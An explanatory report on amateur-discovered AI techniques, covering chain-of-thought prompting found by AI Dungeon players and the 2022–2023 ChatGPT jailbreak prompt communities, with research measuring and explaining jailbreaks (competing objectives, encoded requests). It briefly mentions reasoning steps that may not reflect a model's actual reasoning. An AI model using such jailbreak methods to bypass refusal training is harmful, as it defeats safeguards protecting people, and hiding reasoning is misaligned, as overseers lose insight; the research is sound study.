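# How amateur communities found working AI techniques before researchers explained them

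## Who counts as an amateur, and how to date a discovery

Several techniques commonly used with AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came from people who did not work in AI research. Since 2020, players of a text game, forum users and hobbyists have found ways to get better answers from these models, run them on cheap machines and get around the training that makes them refuse some requests. Researchers explained some of these techniques months or years later, but in other cases the research came first and amateurs spread it or made it practical. Telling these cases apart requires knowing a few technical terms and checking dates carefully.

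### Language models and open weights

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The text a person supplies is the prompt. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once.

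The computation is arithmetic with a set of fixed numbers, often billions, called weights. During training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights are arranged in layers, commonly several dozen. Each layer receives the numbers that represent the text so far (the model's internal state), changes them and passes the result to the next layer.

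Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it a little more on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. Fine-tuning often includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon.

Two yardsticks recur in the cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

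perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

so a model that gave each actual token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens every time. Lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, for instance school mathematics problems with known answers. The two can disagree. A change to a model might barely move its perplexity and still damage its arithmetic, because little of ordinary text depends on arithmetic.

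Outsiders can try more techniques on a model if they can download its weights. With a closed service, the weights stay on the company's computers. The customer sends text and gets text back, perhaps with a few settings to adjust, and the company can alter the model or close the account. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download. Whoever has the files can store the weights less precisely to save memory, fine-tune the model on any examples, average its weights with those of a related model, run a layer twice or leave it out, and read the internal state at every step. The developer cannot take the files back. Outsiders could therefore discover new ways of prompting on closed services, but they could discover techniques that alter the model itself only after somebody released an open-weight model.

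### Amateurs and the three dates

In this report, an amateur is someone who works on a technique without being paid to research it, whatever their credentials. Many of the people in these cases hold degrees or technical jobs, and an interview study of people who attack language models found a similarly broad range of backgrounds. A programmer who alters a chatbot's weights in the evenings counts as an amateur, but would not if a laboratory hired them to do the same work.

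Defining people by role has a precedent in Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), a study of how customers come to invent things. It calls a firm or person a "user" if they expect to benefit from using a product and a "manufacturer" if they expect to benefit from selling it. Boeing manufactures aeroplanes but uses machine tools, so its label depends on the invention. Roles also change over time. One forum user in 2023 later became an author of a research paper on the method. For dating a discovery, the relevant role is the one the person held when the method first worked.

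"Discovered" can mean at least three things, and each case below has a date for each of them where the evidence allows one.

- First use: someone makes the technique work. A forum post with a good answer in it is evidence of this, though weak evidence, since a chatbot chooses its tokens partly at random and might have answered well anyway. The date is also only the earliest one known.
- First measurement: someone tests the technique under controlled conditions, which in the simplest case means the same model and the same questions, with the technique and without it.
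- First explanation: someone proposes a mechanism, and the proposal passes a test that it could have failed. If a technique is supposed to work because of some feature, then taking the feature away should stop it working.

The dates may not fall in this order. A paper may describe and measure an effect before any hobbyist tries it, and a technique may be popular for years without anyone measuring its effect.

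### The steam engine as a test of the scheme

The steam engine is the usual example of a machine that worked before anyone could explain it. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, had a pumping engine working near Birmingham in 1712. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* explains that steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which pulled up a pump rod at the other end of a beam. Marten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who took the plans home in 1726, credited the invention to "ignorant folk who had never acquired a certificate at any University or Academy".

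Ferguson disagrees. He thinks that Newcomen knew the machinery trade well and that the engine could not have been built without the seventeenth-century work on air pressure. Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established that the atmosphere has pressure. Others had tried to make that pressure do work, and in 1690 Denis Papin published a design in which condensing steam created a vacuum in a cylinder fitted with a piston. Newcomen's engine came after the theory of air pressure but before the theory of heat, so whether practice came before theory depends on which theory one means.

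About half a century later, John Smeaton took careful measurements of the engine, varying one feature at a time. According to *A History of Thermodynamics* (Saslow, 2020), he doubled its efficiency without fundamentally changing its design.

The explanation is harder to date. In an 1824 book, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. If one of two ideal, reversible engines running between the same two temperatures were more efficient, it could drive the other backwards, and the pair would produce work from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so he concluded that all such engines must be equally efficient. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, dates thermodynamics from Carnot's book. But Carnot believed that heat passed through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill wheel.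 Saslow credits Rudolf Clausius with the first modern theory, which he built in 1850 on the principle that heat and work convert into each other. Ferguson dates a clear understanding of the engine to around 1860.

Carnot's mistake was natural. *Mysterious Heat*, a short University of Houston essay by John Lienhard, points out that an onlooker at an early engine would have seen pressure and flow, much as in a waterwheel, while the burning coal was out of sight. Watching a machine work can lead people to the wrong explanation of it, which is a good reason to require an explanation to pass a test before assigning it a date.

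Cornwall's pumping engines show why measurement needs its own date. Mine owners there paid dearly for coal, which came from Wales by sea. From 1811 they sponsored a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the design details of the county's engines and the "duty" of each, meaning the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. Nuvolari shows in *Data for engineering design* that fuel efficiency then climbed steadily until the 1840s, as Cornish engineers used steam at high pressure and let it expand in the cylinder. They had no theory to account for the gain, and the accepted theory of heat misled engineers elsewhere. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used that theory to calculate that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish figures went beyond "the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". A year later Robert Armstrong,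 who defended Lancashire practice, called the figures gross exaggerations.

The Cornish figures deserved more credit than Palmer's theory, but they were not quite controlled tests. The engines differed in boiler, steam pressure and pitwork all at once, so a high duty did not by itself show which feature had produced it. The case is relevant to whether a working result came before its explanation, and to how much a measurement can establish without one. It is not evidence about amateurs, because the Cornish engineers were professionals.

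### Why practice might run ahead of theory

Von Hippel starts from what people know and need. In the 1970s, windsurfers in Hawaii began jumping their boards off waves, but they kept flying off in mid-air and hurting themselves. In 1978 one of them, Larry Stanley, remembered a small experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two, others in a group of about ten friends had fitted their own straps. By 1998, a large share of the boards on sale included innovations that users had made.

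Von Hippel argues that this division of labour is general. Users tend to develop products that do something new, and manufacturers tend to improve products for needs they already know about, because information is often "sticky", meaning hard to move from one place to another. In the pages after *Users' Innovate-or-Buy Decisions*, the same book gives an example from a computer factory. Outside developers had built a robot arm that used a camera to find its place on a circuit board. It worked in their laboratory but failed in the factory, because some of the factory's boards were light yellow and all the samples sent to the laboratory had been green. The workers knew that the colour varied but had not mentioned it because they had no idea that it mattered, and the developers had not known to ask.

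Users also give their inventions away more often than economists expected. Secrets are hard to keep when many people know similar things, and someone who publishes gains a reputation and can use other people's improvements. People also contribute for reasons other than pay. In a survey of 684 people who had contributed code to open source projects, 58 percent named a need for the code among their three main reasons, 45 percent named intellectual stimulation, and 41 percent named wanting to become better programmers.

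It is less certain how common user innovation is. In the studies that von Hippel collects, between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users developed or modified products, but he notes that about half of the studies were not designed to find a representative figure. His users are also often not amateurs. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by Users* cites his finding that users developed about 80 percent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments, and most users of those instruments are scientists.

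A quarrel among machine learning researchers in December 2017 produced a different answer. In a speech at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize for an older paper written with Ben Recht. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) summarises his complaint: the field relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood. The post says much the same of cryptography before its modern theory, and adds that alchemists apparently made many useful discoveries. Synced (2017) reported the speech and the angry response from Yann LeCun of Facebook.

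In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied to Rahimi that the engineering artefact almost always comes before the theory. His examples included the telescope, the aeroplane and the steam engine, and he compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and will not study a complicated one until it has some practical importance. He also thought that waiting for theory had done harm, since researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years partly because nobody could prove that their training would succeed.

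Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi granted that alchemical methods are important and speed the field up, and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that people could pass on what they had learned without confusion. In terms of the three dates, LeCun was defending a long gap between use and explanation, while Rahimi was asking largely for earlier measurement.

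### What each account predicts

If von Hippel is right, new techniques should come from people with needs that the developers do not share. A company with a data centre has little reason to squeeze a model into the memory of a home computer, and a company that has trained a model to refuse some requests does not want a version that never refuses. Hobbyists may want both. Gains that everybody wants, such as higher scores in mathematics, should come mostly from laboratories, which have the computing power and specialist knowledge. New techniques should also spread quickly and free of charge, as the footstraps did. It would count against von Hippel if techniques that mainly hobbyists needed kept appearing first in research papers. However, this test does not cleanly separate amateurs from professionals, because laboratory staff use language models too. A researcher who finds a better prompt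 for their own work is a user in von Hippel's sense, as Boeing is with its machine tools, so a technique discovered by users was not necessarily discovered by amateurs.

LeCun claimed that use comes before explanation. He left open who does the inventing, so this should hold for hobbyists and paid engineers alike. On his view, theorists should also turn first to the techniques that have become important in practice. An effect that researchers predicted from theory before anyone had used it would be a counterexample. Rahimi's complaint also implies, although he did not put it this way, that where nobody runs simple experiments, people will keep using some tricks that do nothing because they can't tell them from the ones that work.

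The history of the steam engine gives each account some support. Cornwall, where coal was expensive, took up high-pressure steam decades before the northern textile districts, where Watt's engine seemed good enough. Cornish engineers also shared what they learned. Cornwall accounted for 9.38 percent of British steam patents in the period up to 1812, but 0.89 percent between 1813 and 1852, when its engines improved most. Carnot fits LeCun's account of what draws theorists in. According to APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009), he took up the theory because he was convinced that superior British technology had contributed to Napoleon's downfall. Newcomen fits LeCun's rule less well, because he depended on physics that others had already published. Amateurs who alter a downloaded model are in a similar position, because a laboratory designed and trained it and much of the research behind the design is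 public.

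## Step-by-step prompting in a text game, 2020–2022

In July 2020, people playing a text adventure found that a language model that failed at simple sums would often get them right if a character in the story worked through them aloud, step by step. Going by von Hippel's account, one would expect laboratories, not players, to find this kind of improvement. Researchers published controlled tests of the idea more than a year later, and by 2024 companies were training models to write out steps without being told.

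### AI Dungeon, July 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and was the largest language model yet announced. At first OpenAI let only a limited group of testers use it directly, but others could use it through AI Dungeon, a game run by a start-up called Latitude. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The paid version, Dragon, ran on GPT-3 and cost a few dollars a month. Players could talk to the model as long as the conversation took the form of a story.

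GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic when a prompt asked for the answer outright. OpenAI reported in its paper on the model that GPT-3 got about 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right, even with solved examples in the prompt. Players and early testers found a way around this in July 2020, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, independent writer Gwern Branwen's running record of the technique. They set up a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, players in a thread about the text game did this with Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series. Another player used Lilly, a character from the game *Katawa Shoujo*.

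The fictional setting made GPT-3 more likely to explain its arithmetic, because the model continues whatever text it receives. On the internet, a sum on its own is usually followed by only the answer, but in a story where someone has just asked a clever character to explain a sum, the most likely continuation is an explanation.

Step-by-step prompting was first used around the middle of July 2020, if Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the archived posts in the right order. The directory places three sets of anonymous 4chan posts before two posts of 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid. One of KaryoKleptid's posts went further and had GPT-3 try candidate answers one at a time and check each.

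Many people first heard the story in April 2026, when Alex Reisner published *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"* in *The Atlantic*. Some retellings got the year wrong. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* cites *The Atlantic* for dating the players' discovery to 2022, and puts Google's work in 2023. Reisner's own summary of the article gives 2020 for the discovery. The error matters because a discovery in 2022 would have come after the first academic papers on the subject.

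The posts are good evidence that the trick could work but poor evidence of how often it did, because players could regenerate replies they disliked and nobody counted the failures. The game also probably made the model look worse than it was. Gwern explains that Latitude fine-tuned the model on text adventures, kept only about the last thousand tokens of the story in view, and had GPT-2 write the first reply to any custom prompt. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, used the game to collect questions that GPT-3 would fail. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 the failed questions directly, it solved half of them.

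On the same day as KaryoKleptid's posts, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If a model multiplies correctly with one prompt, it has the ability, no matter how many other prompts fail. This makes it harder to judge a model before release, since a low score may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

### From forum posts to a paper

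Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) records the method in more detail, including its mistakes. Robertson wanted the game's model to add up a list of numbers and began by asking it how. The model's first procedure failed because it started by taking a number from an empty list. Robertson pointed out the flaw and kept asking questions until a usable plan emerged, which was to split off the first number, add it to a running total, and repeat with the rest. Robertson then used separate sessions of the game for the splitting and the adding. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, after Robertson regenerated two replies.

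Other attempts went less well. One session added 0 and 4 and got 5. Another, after a lesson on carrying digits, correctly got 334 for 278 plus 56 but then got 1241 for 115 plus 23. Some readers could not reproduce the results. One pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a different, much less useful reply. Another reader worried that demonstrations like this would tend to hide how much work the human was doing. That criticism is fair for the final run, in which Robertson had fixed the steps beforehand and left the model only single additions to do, but it applies less to a player who just asks Holo to explain.

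The first research paper to take up the idea, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid with getting GPT-3 to break problems into steps. It noted that users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's service had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that the steps helped because a model forced to give its verdict in the first token has to do all the computation in a single pass through the network.

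Their one controlled test measured translation, not reasoning. With OpenAI's original prompt and no examples, a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 scored 18.7 at translating French into English. Adding ten examples raised the score to 27.9. A plainer prompt, with just the names of the two languages and colons, scored 33.3 without examples. The choice of prompt could therefore matter more than adding examples. This made the players' claim about arithmetic more plausible but didn't test it.

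### The controlled tests, 2021–2022

Researchers first measured the effect of writing out steps in models they had trained to do so. In October 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, along with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math problems that became a standard benchmark. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on written solutions, and it solved 20.6 percent of the test problems, compared with 5.2 percent when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer.

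A few weeks later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) named the technique the "scratchpad" in *Show Your Work*. They had models write out intermediate results on tasks ranging from long addition to predicting what a computer program would do. In one task, the model evaluated polynomials and wrote the value of each term in the scratchpad. A model with a few examples in its prompt and no further training got 8.8 percent right when it answered directly and 20.1 percent with a scratchpad. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 31.8 and 50.7 percent. The comparison without fine-tuning is closer to what the players had done about sixteen months earlier.

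Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used ordinary language instead of formal calculations and did not change the model's weights. Each example in the prompt consisted of a question, a few sentences of reasoning and the answer. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 56.9 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 17.9 percent when the same examples omitted the reasoning. The higher score narrowly beat the previous record, held by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the problems and paired with a second model to check its answers.

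Wei and colleagues also tested three large language models on common-sense questions and symbol puzzles, and compared models of different sizes. The technique did not help models with fewer than roughly 100 billion weights, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. This partly explains why users did not discover it earlier. GPT-2 had been public since 2019, but it was far too small for the technique to work, even if its users had tried it with a talking wolf.

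In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the worked examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* describes a procedure with two prompts. The first is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second repeats all of that text and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes. This raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Prompts with hand-written worked examples still did better, reaching 93 percent on MultiArith.

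Kojima and colleagues also compared different sentences, which no forum user had done systematically. With "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which they took from Reynolds and McDonell, the model scored 72.2 percent on MultiArith. With "Abrakadabra" it scored 15.5 percent, slightly less than with no added sentence, so the content of the instruction mattered. However, OpenAI had further trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the scores do not show how well the players' method worked on the model of July 2020.

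### Who was first?

Academic surveys usually trace step-by-step prompting to research laboratories. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that Wei and colleagues first proposed chain-of-thought prompting, and *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) places the scratchpad earlier. Gwern credits the players with the discovery and describes the scratchpad and the chain of thought as rediscoveries. Reisner goes further, saying that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" that gamers on 4chan invented.

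The players weren't the first to have a machine reason in writing. In 2017 Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra questions with written explanations and trained a network to produce an explanation on the way to its answer. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (2022), from MIT, describes the papers of 2021 and 2022 as combining that work with research on prompting, so that a model could explain itself without special training. The players had found the same combination by July 2020. As far as anyone has shown, they were the first to get step-by-step solutions out of a general language model by prompting alone.

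It is harder to show that researchers copied the players than that the players came first. Documents connect the players to Reynolds and McDonell, and those two to one of the sentences that Kojima and colleagues tested. These links do not prove that the teams behind the scratchpad and the chain of thought took the idea from a game. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because schoolteachers give the same instruction every day. An enthusiast's blog post, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, compares the technique to asking a student to "show their work". Gwern's word, "rediscovered", fits the evidence better than Reisner's.

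### Why writing the steps helps

Gwern offers a simple model based on errors. Suppose a problem takes n steps, each step comes out right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = pⁿ

If each of five steps is 90 percent reliable, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59 percent. At 99 percent reliability, it is about 95 percent. A modest improvement in each step therefore makes a large difference to the final result, and the difference grows with the number of steps. Over twenty steps, the chances are about 12 and 82 percent. This may also explain why small models gained nothing from step-by-step prompting, because their steps were too unreliable to chain together. The calculation is only a rough guide, since a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct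 it.

Writing out steps makes the model more reliable because of how it computes. GPT-3 and nearly all later language models are transformers, a type of network in which every token passes through the same fixed stack of layers. To answer 24 × 37 at once, the model must form both partial products, add them and handle the carrying in one pass through the layers, before it emits the first digit. If it first writes 24 × 30 = 720 and 24 × 7 = 168, it can use the text as working memory and only has to add those two numbers to get 888. Gwern suggests that models did not do this by default because people rarely write out their working in the text that models learn from.

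Theorists later made the argument precise. Some problems seem to require a long sequence of operations that can't be shortened by doing many at once. If five cups are swapped many times, for example, their final positions depend on every swap and on the order of the swaps. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly answer certain arithmetic problems of arbitrary length unless its size grows enormously with the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the derivation.

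*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that what a transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate tokens it writes. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process that moves among a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

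Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave perhaps the most intuitive version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. One can build any computation from simple logic gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, if it writes T intermediate tokens. Roughly, it writes each gate's output as a token and looks back at earlier tokens for the inputs.

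These proofs show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but they do not guarantee that training will find such weights or that a real model relies on the steps it writes. Answering those questions takes experiments, and Wei and colleagues ran two informative ones. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra tokens but nowhere to record a result. It also disappeared when the model wrote the reasoning after the answer. Either result could have gone the other way, so 2022 is a reasonable date for the first explanation, about a year after Reynolds and McDonell had proposed one.

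In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers that did benefit from rows of dots on two artificial tasks, but only with carefully designed training data. Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they can't carry an intermediate result forward as written words can. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled results from more than a hundred papers and ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Written steps helped a great deal in mathematics and logic but little elsewhere. On a broad test of general knowledge, almost all the benefit came from cases where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign. This is roughly what one would expect if the steps mainly help with calculations that have to happen in order.

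### From a prompt to a training method

By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, took this further by working through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces o1 and DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in early 2025, to the earlier prompting work. To train such a model, the developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, has it make many attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way learn by themselves to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches. Robertson had to supply the plan and catch the errors by hand. The laboratories therefore did more than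 copy the players, even if the players had the basic idea first.

Once models were trained to reason step by step, asking them to do so helped less. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Models without reasoning training usually improved somewhat on average, but some began to miss questions they had got right without the instruction. Reasoning models' accuracy changed by only about three percentage points in either direction, and their answers took noticeably longer.

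Writing out the steps still matters a great deal. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated that leading models that must answer without writing anything first succeed half the time on problems that take people about three minutes.

The written steps may not honestly reflect how a model reached its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, put the chances that the training rewards honest steps at "not very high" in an interview quoted in NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Models may also come to write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some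 of its reasoning outside the written steps.

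## Jailbreak prompts and the first explanations of them, 2022–2023

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decline some kinds of request and released it on 30 November 2022. Users soon began posting screenshots of it answering such requests anyway. They called the inputs that made it do so "jailbreak prompts", borrowing a word that iPhone owners used for removing Apple's restrictions.

Jailbreakers wanted answers that OpenAI had tried to prevent, whereas AI Dungeon's players had wanted better answers, as OpenAI did. On von Hippel's account, outsiders should therefore have led in jailbreaking, and to a large extent they did. Researchers already knew that people could get a model to answer despite its refusal training, but users posted many prompts online that anyone could copy. The first tested explanation of why the prompts worked came out in July 2023.

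### Who wrote the prompts

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who attacked language models. The researchers approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for further names. The interviewees included research scientists, a PhD student, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education. A few attacked models for a living, but most did it on their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. All said they meant no harm, but people with worse intentions were unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

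Inie and colleagues sort the participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, many of which draw on rhetoric and storytelling and need no knowledge of computing. The participants shared what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset", mixing ingredients without knowing why some mixtures worked. One participant objected to the word "toolbox", because people usually know what a tool does, and preferred "pile of powders and potions". The same person traced the talk of spells and demons to the joke that machine learning is alchemy. Unlike Rahimi, this participant found the attitude useful as a guard against believing one's own theories about the models.

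Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or results, although many thought they should. One described people who generate a hundred replies to the same prompt, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is 12 percent toxic, even though the figure applies only to that prompt. Prompts also stopped working from week to week as developers updated their models, which gave people little reason to study any one prompt for long.

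Professionals still learned from this community. One interviewee belonged to a company's red team, which attacks the company's own product to find weaknesses before others do. The team started with academic methods for attacking machine learning, then went "back to square one" and copied what Twitter users had been doing for the previous six months.

### How the prompts spread

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and several websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. These came from 803 accounts, about 79 percent of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the sharers were amateurs. That is plausible, but how often someone posts does not indicate their job, and the interviews show that some industry researchers also took part.

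The users behind 28 accounts worked much harder than most, refining jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days and sharing an average of nine per account. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved on to newer models such as GPT-4 as companies released them.

The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. Most were small and soon disappeared, but 11 larger ones lasted about 208 days on average. A family usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreak prompts.

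To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreak prompts in public, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Von Hippel, by contrast, describes users who give their inventions away. The windsurfers lost nothing when others copied their footstraps, but a jailbreak prompt could stop working once the developer had seen it.

### How well they worked

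According to Inie and colleagues, a team led by Liu tested 78 jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT in May 2023. Shen and colleagues ran a much larger study. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 main families with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts, and also asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt as a control. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

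The table gives the success rates for three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

| Version | Plain question | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate for plain questions is high because the subjects included political lobbying and legal advice, which the model discussed freely. The effect of the jailbreak prompts is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the March version answered 5 percent of plain questions and 52 percent of those with a jailbreak prompt.

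Users had been making jailbreak prompts longer, to an average of 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. But longer prompts were hardly more successful, as Rahimi's complaint would suggest, and the correlation could easily have been chance. The comparison covered only 55 prompts, though, so it could have missed a modest effect.

In the November version, the model was now much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt attached than the same question asked plainly. Many of the old prompts led it to refuse even to add 1 and 1. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. If so, the safeguard reacted largely to the wording of known prompts rather than to what the user wanted. Small changes in wording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48 percent to as much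 as 86 percent. Three prompts from outside the main families still worked more than 80 percent of the time, and two of them came from Discord.

### The first explanation, July 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. (This is Alexander Wei, not the Wei who led the chain-of-thought study.)

They called the first reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and all three adjust the same weights. These goals usually don't conflict, but someone can write a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The first two kinds of training then favour an answer, and they may outweigh the third. Once the model has started to answer, it is even less likely to stop, because it chooses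 each token based on the ones before it.

The conflict is built into the training method. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to maximise a score that in simplified form is

score = rating of the reply − β × drift from the original model + γ × success at predicting ordinary text

A second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the rating, and the developer chooses β and γ. The last two terms stop the model from losing its general abilities as it learns to get good ratings, but they also limit how far safety training can change it. The same trade-off would apply to a larger model trained on the same score.

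The second reason was mismatched generalization. A model learns from a wide variety of text, but its refusal training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. It can therefore understand some kinds of input that the refusal training never covered, such as text in an unusual encoding, and may answer a harmful request written that way instead of refusing it.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team exercises, and marked every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They then ran the three best attacks on 317 new requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data.

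Two of the attacks relied on competing objectives. For each, the researchers made a control that kept the form of the prompt but changed the element that was supposed to make it work. On GPT-4, the first attack worked on 7 of the 32 requests and its control on 2, while the second worked on 8 and its control on none. On Claude, the first attack and its control both failed, so that comparison was uninformative, but the second attack worked on 5 requests and its control on none. The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation that competing objectives made the attacks work.

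A less obvious implication of mismatched generalization is that an attack can become more effective as models improve. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand encoded requests, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34 percent, compared with 3 percent of the same requests in plain English.

Attacks based on the explanation also worked better than those from the forums. A combination of methods based on both ideas succeeded on 94 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude. The best prompt from a popular sharing site succeeded on 75 percent with GPT-4 but none with Claude. Another prompt from the site failed with both models. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless request presented in that style. As with the November version of GPT-3.5, the defence stopped a familiar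 type of prompt but also blocked some legitimate uses, and other attacks still worked.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they described their confirmation as indirect. Their controls show that particular ingredients mattered, but not that two training goals conflicted inside the model. July 2023 is a fair date for the first explanation, since its predictions could have failed, but the explanation was not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said that researchers did not sufficiently understand why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further experimental support for the second cause.

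### What research had foreseen

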